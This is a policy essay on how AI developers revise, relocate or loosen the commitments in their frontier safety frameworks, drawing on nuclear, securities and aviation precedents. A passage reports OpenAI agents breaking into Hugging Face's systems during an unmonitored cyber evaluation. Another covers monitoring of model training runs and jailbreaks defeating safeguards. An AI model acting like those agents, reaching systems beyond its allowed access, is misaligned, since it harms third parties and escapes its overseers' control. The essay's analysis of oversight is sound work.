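OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* covers more kinds of risk than its *Preparedness Framework* and sets a far lower bar for severe harm. However, the *Preparedness Framework* is more specific about what OpenAI must do. Tier 3 for cyber offence in the new framework is almost the same as the Critical level in the *Preparedness Framework*, but only the *Preparedness Framework* ties that level to a halt in development.

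The Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, and the duty to comply seems to apply only to that document. If so, OpenAI could drop the halt from the Preparedness Framework without changing the document SB 53 covers. General laws against deceiving customers might still apply.

A regulator could still claim that the act covers an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. In the new framework, OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and it refers readers to that appendix for more detail on how it governs deployment. But the reference does not name a version, so OpenAI could rewrite the appendix without changing the new framework.

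European rules add a third text, the framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU Code. The public document is only a summary of it. The AI Office can see the full version, but the public can't.

OpenAI presented the new framework as an addition, so none of this is relocation. But having two sets of nearly identical thresholds would make relocation easy. OpenAI could shorten the Preparedness Framework by replacing its cyber levels with a pointer to the tiers, and the halt could disappear in the process.

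### Good reasons to move a commitment

Some details are dangerous to publish, such as exactly how a company monitors access to its model weights, which would help anyone planning to steal them. Other details are just long, and a reader looking for the conditions under which Northlake would withhold a model should not have to read forty pages on how to run an evaluation. The EU Code calls for only a "high-level description" of a developer's processes. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes this passage in its template for these frameworks.

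Developers also have legal reasons to keep separate documents. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by fixed numbers, while Anthropic uses the term in its ordinary sense and addresses statutory definitions elsewhere. If the law obliges a company to follow a document, the company may hesitate to promise more there than the law requires, since falling short could become a violation. A separate voluntary policy lets it promise more, but its most ambitious promises are then the easiest to withdraw.

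But secrecy alone rarely justifies moving a whole commitment. SB 53 allows a developer to redact its published framework when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Northlake could therefore publish C3 and black out the testers' names. With a redaction, readers can see that something is missing and a copy remains for an investigator. Moving the commitment to an internal manual may provide neither safeguard.

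### How nuclear plants moved detail out of their licences

In the 1990s, nuclear plants in the United States moved a large number of requirements out of their technical specifications, mostly deliberately, as part of a conversion of those specifications. An operator needs a licence amendment to change even a minor line of the specifications. The specifications had also grown so long that the NRC and the industry worried that minor requirements were distracting operators from the important ones.

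The NRC adopted a policy on this in 1993 and wrote it into 10 CFR 50.36 in 1995. An operating limit has to stay in the specifications if it meets any of four criteria:

- It covers instruments that warn the control room of serious deterioration in the barrier around the reactor's coolant.
- It sets a starting condition that the plant's accident analyses assume.
- It covers equipment with a primary role in controlling an accident.
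- It covers equipment that operating experience or risk analysis has shown to be significant for public safety.

Operators could move other limits into documents they controlled, but they could not change those limits freely afterward. Many limits went into the safety analysis report, or into a manual that the operator treated as part of it, so the 50.59 rule applied to any later change. When an operator converted its specifications to the standard format, the NRC's written approval typically came with tables listing each requirement being moved, its new location and the rule that would govern changes to it.

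Certain limits on the reactor core change with each new load of fuel, and operators used to need a licence amendment every time. Since 1988 the NRC has let them move these limits to a separate report, as long as the licence still specifies the NRC-approved methods for calculating them and operators send the NRC the results. Northlake could do something similar with C3 by moving its list of approved testers to another document and keeping the rule for who qualifies in the framework.

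Security and emergency plans have their own change tests, which apply instead of 50.59. Under 10 CFR 50.54(p), an operator may change its security plan without approval if the change does not decrease the plan's effectiveness, and it must send the NRC a description within two months. Much of a security plan is secret, but the NRC holds a copy, so a rule can control changes to text that the public cannot see.

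Emergency plans fall under 10 CFR 50.54(q), which is more demanding. To change a plan without prior NRC approval, the operator must carry out and keep an analysis showing that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness, and the changed plan must still meet the NRC's planning standards. The operator must report the change, with a summary of the analysis, within 30 days of putting it into effect. A change reduces effectiveness if it reduces the operator's capability to perform an emergency planning function. A plant that cut the number of people who could measure radiation outside its fence in the first hour would need approval first, even if the cut made an accident no more likely.

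This kind of test suits technical documents, because an operator can completely rewrite a procedure and still pass if the plan works equally well. It would let Northlake reorganise its Evaluation Standard without a review if outsiders could still find the same problems in a model. But judging that takes more expertise than comparing two sentences, and Northlake would be the first to judge it. The nuclear precedent also depends on a regulator that approved the first move and has a copy of every plan, and voluntary AI frameworks have no such regulator.

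### Promises to the NRC that no rule covers

Nuclear operators also make written promises to the NRC that are not part of the licence or of any plan with its own change test. For example, an operator might volunteer to inspect certain valves every year after an equipment failure. These promises closely resemble the commitments in a voluntary AI framework because they are not legally binding in themselves.

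In 1999 the Nuclear Energy Institute issued NEI 99-04, a procedure for changing commitments that nuclear plant operators have made to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC accepted it the following year. If a rule such as 10 CFR 50.59 governs the commitment, the operator follows that rule. Otherwise the operator considers whether the change could be significant for safety, whether the commitment was needed to comply with a legal requirement, whether the NRC had relied on it, and whether the operator had made it to stop a problem from recurring. Depending on the answers, the operator consults the NRC first, reports the change afterwards in a periodic summary, or makes it without notifying anyone.

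Suppose the operator wants to inspect the valves every two years instead of every year. If the NRC cited the yearly inspections when it approved a repair, the operator would have to tell the NRC about the change. If the operator offered the inspections only as a courtesy, it could probably change the interval on its own.

NRC staff audited each plant's handling of these promises about every three years. They usually concluded that the operator was keeping its promises and had an effective programme for managing changes, which is encouraging, though each audit covered only a sample. A 2011 review by the NRC's inspector general criticised the agency's own part in the system. It found that staff did the audits inconsistently, had different understandings of what counted as a commitment, and had no systematic way to track all commitments.

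Those findings matter for AI frameworks because NRC staff disagreed about what they were tracking even though the agency had a definition, a procedure and a resident inspector at every plant. A test that tracks commitments from one document to another first needs a list of them.

### Keeping track of a commitment after it moves

Northlake could keep a public register that gives each commitment a permanent number. The entry for C3 would list its exact wording, the document and version that now contains it, and who may change it. If Northlake moved C3, the entry would show the new location. If Northlake dropped C3, the entry would remain, marked as withdrawn, and Northlake could not reuse the number.

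The register should take little work to create. Zhu had to give every traced commitment an identifier to do the study, although the numbering restarts with each pair of versions. Deciding which sentences count as commitments is harder. A developer could leave an awkward promise off the register and later claim it was never a commitment. Someone other than the developer should therefore check the first register against the framework, using a definition of commitment as broad as Zhu's.

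For a single large revision, a table showing where each commitment went takes less work. Anthropic could have published one with version 3.0. Its row for the security audits would have pointed to the compliance framework and marked the new text as looser, which would have answered most of the questions about that passage. But such a table records only where each commitment went on the day of the revision. Northlake's two-step manoeuvre with C3 would pass, because the table would correctly show that the wording had moved unchanged.

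To catch the later edit, the test must still cover C3 after it moves to the Evaluation Standard. Whoever applies the test would treat an edit to C3 there as an edit to the framework, and compare it with the last wording that independent reviewers examined. The rest of the standard could change freely, because a test that covered every companion document in full would discourage developers from publishing any. Anthropic's roadmap goals, for instance, would go to review only if they had begun as commitments in the policy. If the test covered every goal, a company would risk a review each time it missed an ambitious deadline it had set itself.

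Moving a commitment into recommendations or goals weakens it immediately, so the move should go to review at that point and doesn't need to be tracked afterward. If the reviewers approve it, the register can list the commitment as a goal from that date.

Changes to an internal document are harder to check because outsiders cannot read it. Northlake could give a reviewer confidential access to the Evaluation Standard, and the reviewer could publish a short statement on whether C3 still has the same wording. Anthropic has described a similar arrangement for its risk reports. In a full external review, the reviewer receives the report with only the redactions needed for legal reasons and has 30 days to comment publicly. The comments cover whether the public redactions are reasonable, without revealing what they hide. Reviewers for C3 would have far less to read, but Northlake would have to trust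 them with its testing methods.

Between visits, Northlake could publish a hash of the internal file, so that outsiders could see when the file had changed and ask the reviewer to look again. But Northlake could leave the file unchanged and tell its staff to follow a different one. The register should therefore name a single file as the governing text for C3. Ignoring that file would then break the commitment, and no screening test is designed to detect broken commitments.

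## Timing revisions around model releases

The simple test gives Northlake the same answer for a revision in the week before a launch as for one six months earlier, but the effects can be very different. C6 bars Northlake from releasing a model above a capability threshold until safeguards are verified. Suppose the framework defines "verified" to mean that testers have attacked the safeguards for ten weeks and no more than 4% of their attacks have succeeded. The simple test treats a 25% change to either number as minor, but that change can decide whether Northlake may release a particular model.

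### Three ways to use the calendar

A developer can revise a commitment before a release so that the upcoming model meets it. Northlake wants to launch in eight weeks and its testers haven't started, so it shortens the required testing period from ten weeks to eight. The 20% cut takes effect immediately.

A developer can also revise its policy after seeing the test results. Northlake's testers work for the full ten weeks and report that 5% of their attacks succeeded. The company raises the limit from 4% to 5%, a change of exactly 25%, and the model passes.

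A developer can also publish the revision when attention is elsewhere, such as on the evening before a public holiday or on launch day, when reporters and researchers are busy with the model. The test's result stays the same, but fewer people will check whether the developer applied the test correctly. Similar timing seems to work on investors. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet found in 2009 that the stock market's immediate reaction to earnings was 15% weaker when companies announced them on a Friday, and that more of the reaction came later.

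The defences against splitting don't help here. If neither number in C6 has changed before, both the rolling and the anchored change are within the tolerance.

Some revisions should come close to a release, because developers learn from testing the model. Suppose Northlake's testers reread the successful attacks and notice that a fifth of them extracted only facts found in a school chemistry textbook. Counting those as successes would be a mistake for any model. Northlake corrects the definition of a successful attack, the attack success rate falls from 5% to 4%, and the model passes.

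Raising the limit to 5% would have let the same model through, but Northlake's only evidence would have been the score. The recount is based on transcripts that a reviewer can read. It would be even more convincing if Northlake had also looked for attacks that testers wrongly marked as failures.

### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published version 2.2 of its safety policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had placed under ASL-3 protections. These protections include a security standard for model weights that covers theft by the company's own employees, with exceptions. According to Anthropic's changelog, the earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A new footnote in version 2.2 excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" and defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has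 standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them.

The policy still covers an office manager who has no way to access those systems, but not a researcher who can request a few hours' access, even if no government has recruited her. Anthropic decides internally who may request access, so the excluded group can grow or shrink without any change to the policy.

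Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and published a redline and its reasons. The company applied ASL-3 partly because a model might help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It argued that this harm would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any question) was more likely than theft to give them that access. It also argued that the few employees able to steal the weights would not change the risk much.

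Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected the day after the release. He doubted that the change was minor, because Anthropic had not explained which systems "process model weights" or how many employees could reach them. Criminal groups remained in scope, but they commonly break in by taking over an insider's account. He also thought stolen weights would matter a great deal once models could automate research, because a less careful developer could use them to speed up its own work.

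Greenblatt's main worry was compliance. The policy required ASL-3 safeguards as soon as Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model needed them. If Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one, the company might have been in breach before 14 May. Greenblatt did not claim to know that it was, and he listed possible innocent explanations, such as temporary controls that satisfied the old text but were too burdensome to keep. The policy allowed such controls, giving the example of storing weights on a single-purpose isolated network. He also credited Anthropic with making its changes easy to find, and thought other companies' security commitments were worse.

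In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans to remove standing privileged access to model weights and to require a second employee to approve each temporary grant. Those controls are aimed at the same insiders that version 2.2 excluded. Anthropic may therefore have been doing more than version 2.2 required, or it may have found the plans harder to carry out than it expected.

In the discussion, one commenter defended late changes, arguing that a company that doesn't understand a risk far in advance may judge it better as the decision approaches, and that an unbiased company would sometimes conclude that a lower standard was enough. Greenblatt replied that a safety policy is useful partly because outsiders can comment on it before it applies. Changing it at the last minute removes that opportunity, so he thought it should count as somewhat bad by default, especially without a good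 explanation. Anthropic had explained the change but not why it came that week.

### OpenAI's framework, before o3 and after Astra

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3, then its most capable reasoning model.

The new version tightened some parts of the framework and loosened others. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would add a report on whether safeguards work, to accompany its reports on capabilities. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research category without thresholds. It dropped the Low and Medium ratings for models, keeping only High and Critical. A critic argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the dropped levels had been useful for comparing models,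 even though neither blocked a release.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if its protections were strong enough, and the revision was a smaller change than it sounds.

OpenAI judged that o3 did not reach High in any category, so it could probably have released the model under the old text too. But under the new text, readers no longer got a rating for persuasion or a Medium rating for any other category. Fortune covered the revision on the day o3 came out and reported that experts were split over it, so the timing did not hide the revision from the press.

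The order of events was different in August 2026. OpenAI reported Astra's possible Critical rating in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, on 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its framework. This looked like the start of a revision made after seeing test results.

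But OpenAI also had a reason to revise its framework that did not depend on Astra's scores. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The framework included little about risks that arise during training, and the incident showed why that mattered.

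OpenAI did not rewrite the framework before releasing Astra. When it confirmed the model's Critical rating on 1 September, it judged the safeguards sufficient for release under the existing text. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It was still using the old levels on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. No successor to version 2 seems to have appeared by mid-November, so there is no revision whose direction could be measured.

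OpenAI's practices have since become stricter. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs in which its strongest models have tools, and it estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes training frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

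In that post, OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, whereas version 2 has the group review every covered model before deployment. The post may use the looser verb only because it also covers research stages that never went to the group. If the eventual rewrite used "may" in the deployment rules, it would weaken them.

When Astra reached the Critical level, the framework still did not specify the safeguards for that level, so the company decided what to require while the model's release depended on the answer.

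### How much a short gap proves

People tend to notice a revision shortly before a release and suspect that one caused the other. To see how often this would happen by chance, suppose a developer makes ten evenly spaced releases a year and revises its framework on a random day:

chance of falling within 14 days before a release = (10 × 14) ÷ 365 = 38%

A developer that revises its policy often will almost certainly do so near a model release at some point. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. If the revision dates were random and there were ten releases a year, the chance that at least one of the eight would fall in the window around a release is 98%.

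Real developers don't all release so often, and the result depends on the pace:

| Revision | Next major release | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 7 days |
| Anthropic 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 days |
| OpenAI version 2, 15 April 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 1 day |
| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 days |

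Anthropic made about five releases in the year to 22 May 2025. At that pace, a revision made on a random date would fall within eight days before a release only 11% of the time. For OpenAI, even at ten releases a year, a one-day gap between a revision and a release would happen by chance less than 3% of the time.

The dates are therefore probably not random, but that doesn't make them suspicious. OpenAI presented o3 as the first model it had assessed under version 2, so it had an ordinary reason to publish the two together. Testing before a release also shows a company where its rules are unclear.

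Suppose an observer thinks that one revision in ten is tailored to a model, and that tailored revisions always come within 14 days before a release. If 38% of other revisions also fall in that window, seeing a revision there should raise the observer's estimate that it was tailored from 10% to about 22%. If other revisions cluster before releases, so that 60% of them fall in the window, the estimate should rise only to 16%.

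Other questions would tell an observer more:

| Question | Anthropic 2.2 | OpenAI version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it loosen a commitment that the next model was about to trigger? | Yes | Probably not, as o3 was below High |
| Would the model have failed under the old text? | Only Anthropic knows | Probably not |
| Had the company seen the results when it drafted the change? | Not public | Not public |
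| Does the stated reason hold for other models? | Yes, it concerns how the harm would happen | Mostly |

The second question matters most, and the developer could answer it easily. If Anthropic had stated on 14 May that its controls also met version 2.1, and an outside auditor had confirmed it, Greenblatt's worry about compliance would have gone away. A reviewer with confidential access could also compare the date of the first draft with the date of the test results. A draft from before the tests would be good evidence that the company had not fitted the text to the score, though it might already have guessed the score from earlier versions of the model.

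### Judging a model by the text it started under

A version lock removes the benefit of a late revision by requiring each model to meet the framework that was in force when its development began. If Northlake raised the limit in C6 from 4% to 5%, the change would help only models it had not yet started developing.

Aircraft certification works similarly. Under US rules, a manufacturer seeking approval for a new design must generally meet the airworthiness standards in effect on the date it applies. An application for a large transport aircraft lasts five years, and a manufacturer that takes longer must meet more recent standards. Manufacturers may choose to meet newer standards before they have to, and the Federal Aviation Administration can add special conditions for unusual features.

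The lock has a different purpose in aviation. It mainly protects manufacturers from a regulator that tightens the rules halfway through a project. With AI frameworks the developer writes the rules, and outsiders need protection from changes that loosen them. A lock that worked both ways would let Northlake ignore its own improvements, so it should work in one direction:

requirement for a model = the stricter of (text when development began, text at release)

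Under this rule, the older insider standard would have applied to Claude Opus 4, because development of a model released on 22 May had clearly begun before 14 May. No one would have needed to judge Anthropic's motives. Anthropic could have met the older standard, asked reviewers to approve an exception, or delayed the release.

It is hard to decide when development begins. Developers often build several releases on one large training run, so Northlake could weaken C6 on Monday, start a short round of further training on Tuesday and call the result a new model. Any model built from an earlier one should therefore inherit the earlier model's lock. So should any model trained on an earlier model's outputs, although that connection is harder to trace. Northlake would also have to register the start date of each large run with an outside party, or it could choose the date later.

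A lock can also hold a developer to a bad rule. If Anthropic was right that guarding against these insiders barely reduced the risk, the old text would have made it spend money or time for little benefit. A quick review would limit that waste, provided reviewers were available in the weeks before a launch, when they would be under the most pressure to agree.

### Making a weakening wait

A waiting period is easier to run, because nobody has to decide when work on a model began. Northlake publishes the new limit of 5%, and for the next 90 days every release still has to meet the old limit.

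The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted such a rule in December 2022. Company insiders may not trade on information the public doesn't have, but Rule 10b5-1 gives them a defence if they set up a trading plan before they learned it. Before the change, some insiders began trading almost immediately after setting up a plan. In 2021 David Larcker and colleagues found that sales under plans with very short delays tended to come before falls in the share price.

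The amended rule makes directors and officers wait to trade under a new plan until 90 days after adopting it or two business days after the company reports its results for the quarter in which they adopted it, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. By then, whatever the insider knew at the start should be public or out of date. Changing the amount, price or timing of the trades counts as adopting a new plan, which restarts the wait. The SEC also restricted overlapping plans, because an insider could set up several and cancel the ones that turned out badly.

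Northlake could try the same trick by announcing a weaker version of C6 every quarter and withdrawing it whenever its models passed under the existing version. A test should treat a withdrawn weakening as if it had never been announced, and allow only one pending change to a commitment at a time.

The comparison is also weaker because a model's test results don't become stale the way an insider's information does. Northlake could finish testing, publish the weaker limit, hold the model for 90 days and release it under the new text. The waiting period would then have given outsiders time to object, but only by imposing a delay that Northlake chose to accept.

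A 30-day wait before a revision takes effect is a compromise. Two weeks would have been enough to delay Claude Opus 4, but a company can usually see a problem coming earlier than that and revise its policy in time. For a developer with ten releases a year, a 90-day wait would cover two or three releases, which is a heavy burden if the old rule really was a mistake. Thirty days would let outsiders read a redline and respond before the change takes effect. California's 30-day rule, by contrast, lets a developer use a change before publishing it.

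Waiting periods are particularly useful for changes too small to go to review. The rise from 4% to 5% passes the simple test, but with a waiting period it would take effect too late to help the model that prompted it. The delay would do little harm to minor changes made in good faith, because they are seldom urgent.

### Registering the pass mark before the test

Northlake could also publish the pass mark for each model before testing it. Medical researchers similarly register the outcomes they will measure before a clinical trial, so that they can't choose the most flattering ones afterwards.

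The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford, checked how well this works by comparing 67 trials published in five leading medical journals with their registry entries or protocols. On average, the published reports correctly gave 76% of the trials' primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and included 5.4 undeclared new outcomes. The team accepted changes that the researchers had openly declared, but still found problems serious enough to write to the journal about 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days.

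Registration let Goldacre's team find the switching but did not prevent it, and the journals often did nothing. If Northlake's model misses the registered mark, the release should automatically go to review, even if Northlake has changed its framework by then.

Anthropic's experience shows the drawback of fixing tests in advance. Its first policy relied on evaluations specified beforehand, and version 2.0 replaced them with a general duty to make the case that a model is far enough from a threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger justified, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. A workable registry would let Northlake change a test freely until testing starts, and log each change. This would still be a weaker safeguard than registration in medicine, where researchers can keep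 themselves from seeing trial results until the end. Developers test models repeatedly during training, so Northlake may already have a good idea of the score when it registers the pass mark.

### Emergencies, and changes that tighten

A lock or a waiting period can occasionally make people less safe. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in hospital software that Northlake's unreleased model can find and repair, but C6 forbids release for another six weeks. An emergency exception would let Northlake give the hospitals' engineers access now.

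An exception of this kind in 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets nuclear operators depart from a licence condition in an emergency if they must act immediately to protect public health and safety and nothing the licence allows would obviously protect people as well. A licensed senior operator must approve the action first, and the plant must notify the NRC within an hour.

Emergency exceptions could become routine. US federal agencies must normally publish a proposed rule for comment, but may skip this step for "good cause". The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010, most often citing good cause. Many of those cases were probably justified. A developer could stretch the exception further by calling a rival's launch an emergency, arguing that losing the lead to a careless competitor would endanger the public.

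The exception should therefore cover only harm that is already happening or about to happen, not competition. It should permit one release to named users without changing the framework's text, so that Northlake can't use it to revise C6 permanently. It should lapse after a few weeks unless reviewers extend it. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch should approve the exception.

These delays should not apply to a change that makes a commitment stricter. US administrative law does nearly the opposite, in that agencies must usually publish a rule 30 days before it takes effect but may lift a restriction immediately. The notice period protects the companies that have to obey the rule, and a developer doesn't need that protection from rules it writes for itself.

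Many revisions tighten some commitments and loosen others, as OpenAI's did in 2025, so the rule has to apply to each commitment separately. If OpenAI's rewritten framework made its new monitoring compulsory but also weakened the requirement to halt development at the Critical level, the monitoring requirement could take effect on the day of publication. The old halt requirement would still apply to Astra, and to every model built from it, until reviewers had examined the change.

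## Writing vague commitments in advance

A version lock protects outsiders only if the old text required something definite. The same is true of an anchored baseline and any other defence that compares a new text with an old one.

A vague baseline is an original policy worded so loosely that later weakening contradicts nothing in it. If the policy settled almost no cases, almost any revision will count as a clarification, and the developer may not need to revise the text at all.

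### Vagueness, ambiguity and discretion

In C5, Northlake promises top safeguards if a model doubles the pace of AI research. A vague version would promise them if a model "substantially accelerates" research. The extreme cases would still be clear, since a 2% speed-up is not substantial and a tenfold one is. But the phrase sets no clear boundary between them, and Northlake will have to make its real decisions in that range.

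An ambiguous text has two or more separate meanings, each of which may be precise. Anthropic could fix its ambiguous phrase "two years of progress in one" by choosing one of its meanings. "Substantially" is vague and has no short list of meanings to choose from, so fixing it requires setting a threshold.

A commitment can also be clear but leave the choice to the developer. If C5 said that Northlake "may apply top safeguards" when a model doubles the pace of research, Northlake could apply none of them and still comply.

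### Two routes to a vague C5

Northlake could write "substantially accelerates" into its first framework. In the first year, its staff treat a doubling of the normal pace as substantial. A year later they require a tripling, and the year after that, five times the normal pace. Nobody applies the screening test, because the text has not changed.

Alternatively, Northlake could start with "doubles the pace of" and later revise it to "substantially accelerates". The 25% tolerance can't be applied to this change because the new text contains no number. Whoever applies the test has to judge the wording, and might well conclude that the new phrase is at least as strict, since an 80% speed-up is less than double but could still count as substantial. If the edit passes, Northlake can raise its working definition to three times and then five times the normal pace without another revision.

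A reviewer can catch this edit by testing the same cases against both texts. If a model exactly doubles the pace of research and Northlake applies no safeguards, Northlake has violated the old C5, but it is unclear whether it has violated the new one. The edit therefore doesn't meet the definition of a clarification, even though the new text never explicitly permits anything the old one forbade.

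### Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research

Google DeepMind made a change of this type in 2025. In version 2.0 of its framework, a model crossed a threshold if it had been used, or could be used, to speed up AI development so much that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), covers only a model that "has been used" this way, and compares progress with "historical rates".

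| Case | Crosses the threshold in 2.0? | In 3.0? |
|---|---|---|
| A model has doubled the pace of progress compared with 2020–2024 | Yes | Unclear |
| A model could double it, but nobody has used it to do so | Yes | No |
| A model has raised the pace by half | Unclear | Unclear |
| A model has raised the pace by 2% | No | No |

The new baseline is also vague, because Google DeepMind could choose either 2020–2024 or 2025 as the "historical" period. If progress in 2025 was already 50% faster than in 2020–2024, double the older rate would be only a third faster than the 2025 rate (2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33).

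Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, that the company had "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. "Sharpened" can mean narrowing a threshold to the worst threats, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that the company had removed a number. Zhu coded the change as a partially announced weakening.

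Google DeepMind had some reasons for the edit. There is no agreed measure of AI progress, so "2x" may have looked more exact than it was. The company also wrote that it might judge this threshold from its own experience of speeding up research, which fits a threshold based on actual use. And once the threshold is crossed, the company now requires a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptably low) before large internal deployments as well as external ones. But outsiders can no longer identify when this stronger requirement takes effect. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3.1, published in April 2026, keeps the same wording.

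Under Zhu's coding rules, items after "e.g." are illustrations, and changing one is not material unless the rule itself changes. That is sensible for most examples, but a developer could put every number it publishes after "e.g." and later delete them without making a material change. A test should treat a numerical example as a case the rule covers. For instance, "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" means that a doubling counts, though other cases may count too.

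Other thresholds lost detail in the same revision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, points out that version 2.0 had two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks, while version 3.0 has one, with no numerical benchmarks. The threshold for biological and similar weapons used to name specific kinds of help, such as scientific protocols with both peaceful and military uses. It now refers to help "in reference scenarios", which the framework does not list.

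### Safety cases that "may be updated"

Google DeepMind also made updating its safety cases optional. In version 2.0, it promised that a safety case "will be updated" through further adversarial testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" (watching how a model behaves and how people use it after release).

Suppose Google DeepMind releases a model with a safety case that assumes outsiders rarely defeat the model's safeguards, and six months later a reliable method of defeating them spreads online. Under version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company would break its commitment if it didn't update the safety case. Under version 3.0, it could leave the safety case unchanged and nobody could show that it had broken a commitment.

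Google DeepMind removed "if deemed necessary" in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework and added that monitoring includes information about incidents. But safety cases still only "may be updated", so the commitment to update them is hardly firmer. The company promises that material updates "will be submitted" for internal review, but it does not have to make any.

Some of the framework's requirements can also weaken without an edit. A model's security can count as adequate if it matches the security that other developers apply to similar models, so if those developers cut their security, Google DeepMind can cut its own. The SaferAI researchers found similar comparisons in Meta's and Anthropic's frameworks.

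### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Until June 2026, xAI's framework required a model's dishonesty rate to be below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. xAI also planned to add limits based on other benchmarks. According to Zhu, the version of 30 June replaced this with a statement that xAI decides whether each risk is acceptable by applying acceptance criteria with a margin of security. xAI published no account of the revision, which made 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened the framework.

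The old limit was lax, since a model that lied in 49% of the tests would have passed, but anyone could run the benchmark and check whether a model met it. The new sentence closely resembles the EU Code's instructions to signatories on accepting risk. xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, so it has promised the public little beyond what it already had to do for the AI Office. The Code also calls for signatories to define their risk levels in measurable terms, so xAI may have given the office numbers that the public cannot see.

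xAI had removed details before. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version that August did not. In between, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The draft wasn't binding, and its thresholds may have been badly chosen, but the final text gave readers no way to see that Grok 4 had exceeded thresholds xAI once proposed.

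### How loose the frameworks are

The SaferAI researchers scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. In the 2026 revision of their paper, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A framework combining the best passage from any developer on each criterion would score 54%.

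| Part of the framework | Median score | Best passages combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks, including thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept in terms outsiders could check. They tended to write "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would qualify.

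Only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the analysis, and the researchers found that both had weakened them without clear justification. xAI dropped its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed its promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "may notify". The researchers contrast both companies' changes with Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, which Anthropic explained openly.

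These scores measure more than vagueness. A framework also loses points for omitting a topic, and the researchers deliberately scored "may" below "will". They set a standard that no AI developer was likely to meet, scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework rather than later versions, and relied on their own judgement. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

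The researchers accept that loose wording may suit a document meant to help a company learn. It becomes a problem when a law or a screening test treats the document as binding.

### Why a test could produce vaguer promises

In 1980 the economist Martin Weitzman published a model of what he called the ratchet principle. A manager earns a bonus for every unit of output above a target, and the planner raises future targets when output is high. Extra output therefore earns money this year and makes the bonus harder to earn in later years. Weitzman worked out how much of the incentive is left:

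remaining incentive = bonus per unit ÷ (1 + λ ÷ r)

Here λ is the share of any extra output that the planner adds to the next target, and r is the interest rate the manager uses to value future income. If the bonus is $1 per unit, λ is 0.5 and r is 10%, the remaining incentive is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17 cents per unit. The manager loses the other 83 cents because later targets are higher.

A screening test could have a similar effect on safety commitments if it turns today's promise into tomorrow's minimum. The argument has four premises.

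The revisions that Zhu traced support the idea that a developer will sometimes want to loosen what it promised. A screening test deliberately makes a precise promise harder to loosen, because a review takes time and may end in refusal.

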